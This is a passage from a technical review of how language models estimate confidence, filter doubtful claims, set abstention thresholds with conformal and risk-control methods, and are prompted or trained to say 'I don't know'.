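| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Checking each claim against other samples did better in all ten comparisons. It also takes far more computation, because an answer with 25 claims needs ten more responses and 250 checks, one for each claim against each response. Five samples did almost as well as ten.

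A newer model did better when asked directly, though on very little data. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, each with a stated confidence. The average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. But Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90.

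In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 graded the claims and marked 20 as contradicted. Meyer and colleagues checked those verdicts by hand and overturned 15, which is a reason to distrust automatic grading. Bouchard and colleagues graded with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o agreed with it on 89% to 92% of a sample of claims, which is reassuring unless the two models make the same mistakes.

### Combining the two scores

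Mohri and Hashimoto combined the two approaches. They sampled five more answers, then scored each claim by adding a point for every answer that supported it and subtracting a point for every answer that contradicted it. Many claims tie with so few samples, so they used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. This combined score did better than stated confidence alone, but the comparison doesn't show how much the tie-breaking contributed.

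On short trivia answers, Meyer and colleagues tested a simple average of the model's stated confidence and the answer's agreement with three extra samples. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but chance could explain both changes. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors appeared in all three extra samples, so including agreement raised the scores of those wrong answers. The case for combining the two scores in long answers is still weak.

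### Answers with no false claims

Mohri and Hashimoto wanted to guarantee that a chosen share of the shortened answers would contain no false claims. They call this conformal factuality. For each answer in a graded set, they find how high the threshold must be to remove every false claim. In the Lovelace example, it must be above 0.75. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to choose a threshold high enough for the required share of answers. The guarantee holds on average for new questions like the graded ones.

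They tested this on GPT-4 around the start of 2024, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and did the grading themselves. About a quarter of the original biographies had no false claims, and removing about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the steps had a similar effect.

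Many of the removed claims may have been true. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the biographical claims made by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, the share that were true rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes roughly 23 of the 28 false ones, but also roughly 27 of the 72 true ones, more than a third of the correct information.

P(True) can also score individual claims. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano wrote answers of three to five sentences, split them into claims and judged whether each was factual. The system kept the error rate among released claims below 30%, but released only 31.8% of the claims. This low coverage may not be due only to P(True), because the system had to learn its threshold from limited feedback as it ran.

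### Making a claim vaguer

A model may have low confidence that Lovelace was born in London but high confidence that she was born in England. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) therefore replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. The model writes increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim and states its confidence in each version. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. For example, the false claim "She died in 1853" might become "She died in the 1850s", which is true.

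Counting claims would treat these two statements as equally informative, so Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows the possibilities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all people and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the set of people who fit the claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains.

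With this measure of coverage, making claims vaguer gave a lower AURC than deleting them for all five models tested. For GPT-5.2's biographies, AURC fell from 0.116 to 0.075. The average improvement was 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. A simpler method, in which the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim, came much closer than deletion did, with average gaps of 7% and 8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from allowing vagueness, and less from the ordered series of versions.

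Making claims vaguer can't make up for a model that knows little or judges its claims badly. On biographies, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had an AURC of 0.71 when claims were deleted and still had one of 0.59 when they were made vaguer instead.

Editing an answer can also mislead its readers. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer sounds more confident than the original, although some errors remain and the reader can't see where the model was unsure. Their software therefore also returns the original answer, along with each claim's score and whether the claim was removed.

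### Claims out of context

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before scoring begins. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and the model missed only three, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they contained "he" without naming anyone. These error rates are low, at least for encyclopedic text.

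Even a clear claim can be hard to test. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most scores for short answers can't be applied directly to a claim within a longer text. One workaround is to turn the claim into a question and see whether the model answers it consistently. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, this method had AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies, even with the best way of comparing the answers. They give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." If the model is asked what her profession was, "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so variation among correct answers looks like doubt. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away.

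Filtering can also change an answer's meaning even when every remaining claim is true. GPT-4's response to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that more information was needed to identify the right one. After filtering, Mohri and Hashimoto's system returned a short biography of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. They present this as a success because the false claims are gone, but filtering also removed the warning that the question was ambiguous. A reader who meant someone else would get a confident answer about the wrong man.

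Rejoining the claims can also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the final text assumes that the model neither adds nor drops a claim when it merges them. They suggest showing the list of claims alongside the text so that users can compare the two.

### Steps that depend on one another

Deleting a step from a proof can leave later steps without support, whereas deleting a person's birthplace from a biography doesn't affect the rest. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates this with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof assumes that the root equals a fraction $p/q$, derives $p^2 = 2q^2$, and concludes that $p^2$ is even. If the system deletes the equation, the claim that $p^2$ is even has no justification.

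*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring each remaining step to be both correct and supported by earlier steps. The system draws a graph of which steps depend on which, removes the steps with low scores, and then removes everything that depends on them. This is equivalent to giving each step $v$ the lowest score among itself and all the steps it relies on, written $A(v)$:

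$$\tilde{s}(v) = \min_{u \in \{v\} \cup A(v)} s(u)$$

Suppose the assumption scores 0.95, the equation 0.70 and the conclusion 0.90, and the equation and conclusion are both correct. With a threshold of 0.80, scoring each step separately deletes only the equation. The graph method also deletes the conclusion, because its score falls to 0.70. The result is coherent but shorter, and the system has lost two correct steps instead of one. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the remaining steps help answer the question.

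The same dependence means that one wrong step can make later steps wrong. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add $i^5$, $i^{-25}$ and $i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. It gave all three the value $i$ and reached $3i$. The second value should be $-i$, so the total is wrong even though the addition is right. A judge that checked only whether the last step followed from the others would accept the total. The filter removed both the wrong value and the total, leaving a partial solution with $i^{-25}$ still to work out.

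Errors can also spread through ordinary prose. A model that has invented a person's birthplace may then name a school there. *IUQ* (2026), a method for scoring claims in long answers, therefore lowers the confidence scores it gives to claims that follow an inconsistent one. Of the weightings compared, the one in which this reduction fades exponentially worked best.

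## Setting the threshold for abstaining

How high a confidence score should be before the system releases an answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, releasing it earns on average $p - k(1-p)$ points. This is more than abstaining earns when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

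If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.75, and for a 9-point penalty the threshold is 0.90. If there is no penalty, the system should always answer.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) states the same rule in terms of the threshold $\tau$. A right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so $k = \tau/(1-\tau)$. At the paper's two main thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, a wrong answer loses about 1.9 and 5.7 times what a right answer earns.

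The rule weighs the penalty for a wrong answer against a probability, so it works only if the score is calibrated. A score that only ranks answers needs a threshold fitted on graded questions. In the earlier table of ten answers, with $k = 3$, releasing the top three earns 3 points, the top four earns 0, the top six earns 2, and releasing all ten loses 6. The best threshold on these answers is therefore 0.85. If every score were halved, the best threshold would also halve, and the same answers would be released.

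### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration turns a ranking score into a probability. P(True) comes from a difference $z$ between two logits, and the usual corrections change $z$ before the logistic function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(z/T) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(az + b)$$

The first correction is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used with $T = 2.5$, and the second is logistic regression. For both, a program chooses the constants that best predict which answers in a graded set are right.

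Temperature scaling can only move scores towards 0.5 or away from it. If a model gives most of its wrong answers a P(True) above 0.5, no temperature will bring those scores below 0.5, but logistic regression can shift the whole scale. For example, logistic regression with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$ turns 0.95 into 0.62 and 0.50 into 0.27.

Terven and colleagues measured the effect of calibration by having Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions and judge its own answers. They fitted the logistic correction on 500 other TriviaQA questions. With the raw P(True) scores, the system released answers to 71.0% of the questions and lost 0.075 points per question, averaged over the two thresholds. With the corrected scores, it released answers to 20.2% and gained 0.024 points per question. The AUROC was 0.779 in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from calibration.

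The correction could not make P(True) better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the stricter threshold, the system released only two of the 2,000 answers, because hardly any had a corrected probability above 0.85. Fitting the same kind of correction on 8,000 more graded answers made no difference. When Terven and colleagues instead used those 8,000 answers to fine-tune a copy of the model as a judge, the AUROC rose to 0.852. The system then released 30.9% of answers, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

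### Fitting a threshold

Fitting a threshold directly takes five steps:

1. Collect graded questions like those that users will ask. They should not be questions used to train or recalibrate the score.
2. Have the model answer them, and record each answer's score and whether it is right.
3. Sort the answers by score and plot risk against coverage.
4. Choose an operating point. This could be the threshold that earns the most points, or the one with the highest coverage at an acceptable risk.
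5. Measure coverage and risk at that threshold on a second graded set, and report the sampling error.

The sampling error depends on how many answers the system releases, not on how many questions it receives. For a threshold fixed in advance, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound on the gap between the measured risk $\hat{R}$ and the true risk $R$ when the system releases $n$ answers:

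$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| > \epsilon\big) \le 2 e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 100 released answers, the measured risk is within 13.6 percentage points of the true risk at least 95% of the time. With 1,000, it is within 4.3 points. These margins are wider than necessary when errors are rare. At 10% coverage, it takes 1,000 graded questions to get 100 released answers.

The second graded set is necessary because the threshold looks too good on the set used to choose it. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often such a threshold fails on new data. They had GPT-4-turbo predict which of two summaries people would prefer, and wanted 90% of the released predictions to agree with people. They chose the lowest threshold that met this target on 500 graded comparisons, then tested it on other comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the threshold met the target 47.5%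 of the time. This is about what one would expect, because the lowest passing threshold leaves no margin for sampling error. Simply assuming perfect calibration and setting the threshold at 0.90 met the target 42.0% of the time.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods build in the missing margin. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use one to limit how often a user receives a wrong answer. They tested it on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023:

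1. The model answers each of $n$ graded questions by always choosing the most probable token, then samples ten more answers.
2. The model judges how many of the ten samples match the first answer. That number is the confidence score.
3. For each possible threshold, a program counts the wrong answers that the system would release. An abstention never counts as an error.
4. If $e$ is the number of wrong answers released and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate, the program picks the lowest threshold for which
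$$\frac{e + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$
5. The system uses that threshold for new questions.

With 99 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may release at most four wrong answers. If the threshold were set on all 100 questions, the 99 plus the new one, it could release at most five. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that its answer is one of those five is at most 5%. The new answer hasn't been graded, so the threshold has to allow for it being wrong, which leaves room for four errors among the 99. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one set on all 100, so it releases no more wrong answers, and the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the new question stays within 5%.

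Exchangeability is the assumption that the new question could have been any of the 100. It means that shuffling the questions would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy it. It fails if the graded questions come from a benchmark and users ask about something else, or if the topics change over time.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, including P(True), but a poor score makes the system abstain more often. On TriviaQA, likelihood did about as well as counting matches, but it did considerably worse on a dataset with longer answers.

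The extra error in the formula matters most when there are few graded questions. On the dataset with longer answers, with a limit of 10% and 100 graded questions, including the extra error reduced the average share of questions answered wrongly from 10.0% to 7.5%, but raised the share of abstentions from 7.7% to 14.9%. With 3,200 graded questions, the two versions gave almost identical results.

Even if the mix of questions stays the same, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of graded questions, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions that hold with, say, 95% probability for the set actually used, but these add a larger margin to the measured error rate. With 1,000 graded questions, a simple version adds about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for the average guarantee.

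Second, the method controls only the error rate that the grader measures. A language model graded the longer answers, and given that grader's calibration, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. A measured limit of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of 10%.

### Two error rates

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets 5 wrong. Then 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, but 25% of the released answers are wrong. Conformal abstention, as described above, limits the first figure. The second is the risk, and it matters more to someone who has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it. The two are related by

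$$\text{wrong answers per question} = \text{coverage} \times \text{risk}$$

A limit on the share of all questions answered incorrectly can be nearly meaningless at low coverage. A system that answers only 4% of questions meets a 5% limit even if every answer is wrong.

Risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it, as happened in the table of ten answers. The argument behind conformal abstention doesn't apply to risk, because it relied on a stricter threshold never increasing the quantity being controlled.

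Several methods instead calculate how high the true risk could plausibly be. If the system released $m$ graded answers at some threshold and $w$ were wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is

$$R^{+} = \sup \big\{ R : P(\text{Bin}(m, R) \le w) \ge \delta \big\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(m, R)$ is the number of errors among $m$ answers if each is wrong with probability $R$. The bound is the highest error rate at which $w$ or fewer errors would have a probability of at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 46% for 5 errors among 20 released answers and 31% for 50 among 200. Even with no errors, it takes 29 released answers to bring the bound below 10%.

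This bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will sometimes pick one whose bound is too low by chance. There are three ways to deal with this:

- Fix a list of $K$ thresholds beforehand and replace $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that this works. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 50 errors among 200 answers rises from 31% to 34%. (Their printed algorithm uses $\delta$ and takes its thresholds from the graded data, so copying it doesn't give the guarantee they prove.)
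- Start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step, stopping before the bound first exceeds the limit. Jung and colleagues do this without dividing $\delta$. The starting threshold must still release enough answers, or the search ends at once.
- Choose the threshold on one graded set and calculate the bound on another, as in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). This needs no correction but leaves fewer answers for each step.

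In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested the Clopper–Pearson bound on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Over 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, the average risk stayed below the limit. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, with a risk limit of 15%, the system released 85% of the model's correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier conformal method.

One rule for setting the threshold adds a small allowance for error and then takes the most permissive threshold that looks safe. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this rule can exceed its risk limit. They constructed a case with 25 graded answers in which the risk is 20.8% against a limit of 20%, a small excess that disproves the claimed guarantee.

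The replacement rule is safe on average over possible graded sets but can be very cautious. On TriviaQA with the same 20% limit, it released 39% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers, and 10% of those were wrong. The flawed rule released 64%, and 20% of those were wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the replacement released 0.4% of answers. Methods that test thresholds against a confidence bound are the better default because they released more answers than the replacement in 51 of 60 comparisons.

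No method can meet every risk limit, because if even the highest-scoring answers are often wrong, the only safe choice is to abstain on everything. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) shows that a suitably calibrated score would be enough to meet any limit. When its algorithm cannot meet the limit, it reports the lowest risk it can achieve. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for separate claims assumes exchangeability, as conformal abstention does.

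### When the questions change

Terven and colleagues also tried their TriviaQA correction on 500 questions from Natural Questions, without refitting it. If the probabilities were still calibrated, fewer than 35% of the released answers would be wrong at a threshold of 0.65, and fewer than 15% at 0.85. The table compares the recalibrated P(True) with the fine-tuned judge.

| Questions | Threshold | P(True): coverage | Risk | Fine-tuned judge: coverage | Risk |
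|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 23% | 41% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 21% | 11% |
| Natural Questions | 0.65 | 21% | 63% | 15% | 46% |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4% | 34% |

At the lower threshold, P(True) stayed well within the permitted risk on TriviaQA but far exceeded it on Natural Questions. The 100% at the higher threshold comes from a single answer, which was wrong. The fine-tuned judge did better on average, but its risk was also too high at both thresholds. Under the cost rule, both systems would have scored higher on Natural Questions by never answering.

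Refitting the correction would solve only part of the problem, because P(True) was also worse at ranking answers on Natural Questions, with an AUROC of 0.648, down from 0.779. With new constants, the system would probably have abstained on nearly everything, which is safer but not very useful. The fine-tuned judge kept more of its ranking ability, with an AUROC of 0.787.

The failure may look worse than it was, because a program marked answers wrong unless they exactly matched a reference answer. A person, helped by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right, 19 of them on Natural Questions. With these corrections, the fine-tuned judge's loss on Natural Questions shrank from 0.012 to 0.004 points per question, which is consistent with breaking even. The review covered only some of the responses, and the study used one model with its extended reasoning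 turned off.

A threshold fitted on one source of questions needs checking on a sample from any new source. The guarantees above don't cover such a change, because they all assume that new questions resemble the graded ones. The threshold also needs checking if the developer changes the model or the prompt, because either change can affect both the answers and the scores.

### After the system abstains

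So far, abstaining has earned 0 points, as if the question ended there. In practice, the system can search for a relevant document and try again, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. If the next step earns $v$ points on average after subtracting its cost, the system should release the first answer when

$$p > \frac{k + v}{1 + k}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and abstaining earns 0, which puts the threshold at 0.75. If a stronger model takes the passed-on questions and gets 90% of them right, abstaining earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, or 0.5 after deducting 0.1 for running that model. The threshold then rises to 0.875. If abstaining only annoys the user and loses 0.2 points, the threshold falls to 0.70. The 90% must be measured on questions that the first model passed on, since these are usually harder than average.

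The grading step also adds compute to every question. Suppose an answer from the first model takes 1 unit of compute, a P(True) check 0.1 and an answer from the stronger model 20. If the first model's answers pass the threshold 60% of the time, the average is 1.1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.1 units, less than half of what always using the stronger model would take. If the system instead samples ten more answers to measure agreement, the average rises to 11 + 8 = 19 units, which removes almost all of the saving. For very short answers, the check takes relatively more compute.

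Jung and colleagues tested a chain of three models on predicting which summary people prefer. Mistral 7B judged every comparison first, GPT-3.5-turbo judged those where Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4-turbo judged those where GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence was also too low. Each model had its own threshold. To measure a model's confidence, the researchers prompted it five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities.

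With a target of 90% agreement with people, the chain judged 55.7% of the comparisons, and the two cheaper models made more than half of those judgements. It met the target in 90.8% of the 1,000 random splits, close to the 90% the method guarantees. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 80%, the chain judged 79.1% of the comparisons, and the cheaper models made 88.1% of those judgements. These results come from older models predicting preferences, so the savings may differ for factual questions.

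Retrieval can be another step in such a chain. Kadavath and colleagues found that a relevant article in the prompt can raise P(IK), so a second attempt may well pass where the first failed. But an answer based on a document needs its own threshold. That threshold should be fitted on graded questions that the first step declined, because a general sample would be easier than the questions that reach this step.

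When people handle the questions the system abstains on, the threshold can depend on how many they have time to answer. If 1,000 questions arrive each day and the staff can answer 200, the system has to release at least 80% of its answers or leave some questions unanswered. The operator can then check whether the risk at 80% coverage is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the threshold outside the model, since an operator can change it without retraining.

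## Leaving the decision to abstain to the model

An external threshold requires a confidence score, graded questions for setting the threshold, and software that withholds low-scoring answers. A model can also decline by itself, by writing "I don't know" instead of an answer. Developers can ask for this behavior in the prompt or fine-tune the model to decide when to decline, which is called abstention training. Neither method needs a confidence score or a second run of the model, but the operator can't easily adjust how often the model declines.

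### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else never penalizes a guess. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains. The guesser scores 64 points with 36 errors, and the abstainer scores 60 with none. A developer who selects or trains models by this score will end up with one that guesses.

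Their remedy is to change the scoring and tell the model how it will be scored. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, and the prompt states the value of $t$. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the guesser still has 64 points, but the abstainer has 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90.

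This is the earlier cost rule on a different scale. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1 - t$ gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so the penalty is 3 points when $t = 0.75$.

The remedy works only if models can act on the stated rule. They need an internal estimate of how likely their answer is to be correct, and they must decide whether to answer by comparing that estimate with $t$.

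### Whether confidence drives the decision

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek-V3 model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and ran the experiment in four phases.

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and then used a separate prompt to ask the models to state their confidence. In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.

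GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its Phase 1 probability had been low. At a probability of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The probability affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or the topic did.

GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended on its confidence but did little to improve its accuracy. It got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1 and 69.1% of those it chose to answer in Phase 2. Abstaining at random would have left the figure at about 63.7%. The Phase 1 probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for these questions, applying a threshold to the probabilities outside the model, with the same coverage, would have left at least 81% of the released answers correct.

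The prompt may partly explain this. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one, and an instruction to abstain if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o may therefore have been judging whether the correct answer was listed as well as whether it knew the answer.

### Changing the confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal states directly, a technique called activation steering:

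1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and measured how far the probability of its best option exceeded the probability of abstaining.
2. They averaged the internal states over 25 questions with a large margin and over 25 with a small one, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the "high-confidence" vector.
3. While Gemma processed 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this vector to its internal states, or subtracted it.

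Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest subtraction raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest addition lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with the strongest subtraction and 53.7% with the strongest addition. In a statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how confidence translated into abstention accounted for 26%.

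This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from the margin between answering and abstaining, and Gemma abstains whenever that margin is negative, because the software picks the most probable option. A vector that widens the margin will reduce abstention almost by definition, whether it represents confidence in an answer or just a tendency to avoid option 5. A vector built from Phase 1, which had no option to abstain, would have been a cleaner test. The researchers used Phase 2 so that the vector would come from the setting where they applied it.

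Verbalized confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the option probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a separate self-assessment contributes to the decision to abstain. They add that their results don't prove this, and two noisy measurements of a single internal quantity could also each improve the prediction.

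They also trained probes on Gemma's internal states from just before it answered. The probes predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well, but their AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.59. The states also contained no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention. The model's decision therefore seems to depend on the same fallible signals that an outside system can measure.

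### Giving the model a threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold $T$, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as $T$ rose, but not at the right points. Let $C$ be its Phase 1 confidence in percent. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would abstain half the time when the stated threshold equaled its confidence ($T_{50} = C$). At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording until $T$ reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

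Zong and colleagues give the model a scoring rule instead of a threshold. In their I-CALM prompt, they ask for an answer and a confidence, and offer +1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". They also list five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.7.

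The table compares I-CALM with an external threshold on verbalized confidence, set to release the same share of answers. The questions come from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, the model was asked for its best guess to check whether the withheld answer would have been right.

| Model | Coverage | Risk with I-CALM | Risk with outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
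| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves the quality of abstention by 28.7% on average. They measure this quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. It fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama 3 8B, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, a small model released in 2024. For the two newer models, I-CALM and the outside threshold performed about equally well.

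None of the three models followed the payoffs well. Answering was worthwhile only if fewer than 30% of the released answers were wrong, and all three models had a higher error rate. GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining.

The size of the payoffs also had too little effect. In a version without the five principles, when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was at least 99.4% sure, but the share of released answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. With a reward of 40 points for abstaining, abstaining was always the better choice, yet the model still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of.

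### The wording and the number

An instruction to abstain can affect a model even if it ignores the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the instruction from that of the threshold in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. The prompts used the rule from Kalai and colleagues, with different values of $t$. Half of them also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the 12 models abstained.

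| Prompt | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line changed the abstention rate far more than the threshold did. Models given the line abstained on nearly every question, including many they could have answered. Without it, they even abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher.

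Individual decisions were inconsistent too. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it should also decline it at 0.9, unless its estimate of the probability changes with the prompt. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

A model might fail to follow the threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 70%, and the rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.037.

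Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, with 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered real questions with the extra line in the prompt, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points. Apparently, being able to compare two stated numbers didn't help them decide when to withhold their own answers. Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's response in Phase 4, though badly scaled, suggests that larger models may follow a threshold better.

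Moon also compared the instruction with an outside threshold on P(True), recalibrated on graded questions from the same datasets. The outside threshold answered 46% of the questions at $t = 0.5$, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the instructed models answered 7% to 9% whatever the threshold. The outside threshold earned clearly more points at 0.5. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9, both scored about the same as always abstaining.

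The advantage depended on having suitable graded questions. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with $t = 0.75$, the method released too many wrong answers and scored worse than the instructed models.

### Training a model to decline

Training may work better than a prompt because it can use graded answers. Zhang and colleagues compare three methods of abstention training.

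R-Tuning (2024) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The starting model first answers the training questions, and a grader marks its answers. Each training example contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention. One weakness is that the labels describe the starting model, and training may change what the model knows.

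TruthRL (2026) uses reinforcement learning, so it grades answers that the model produces during training. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. More generally, if an abstention earns $r$, answering pays when

$$2p - 1 > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

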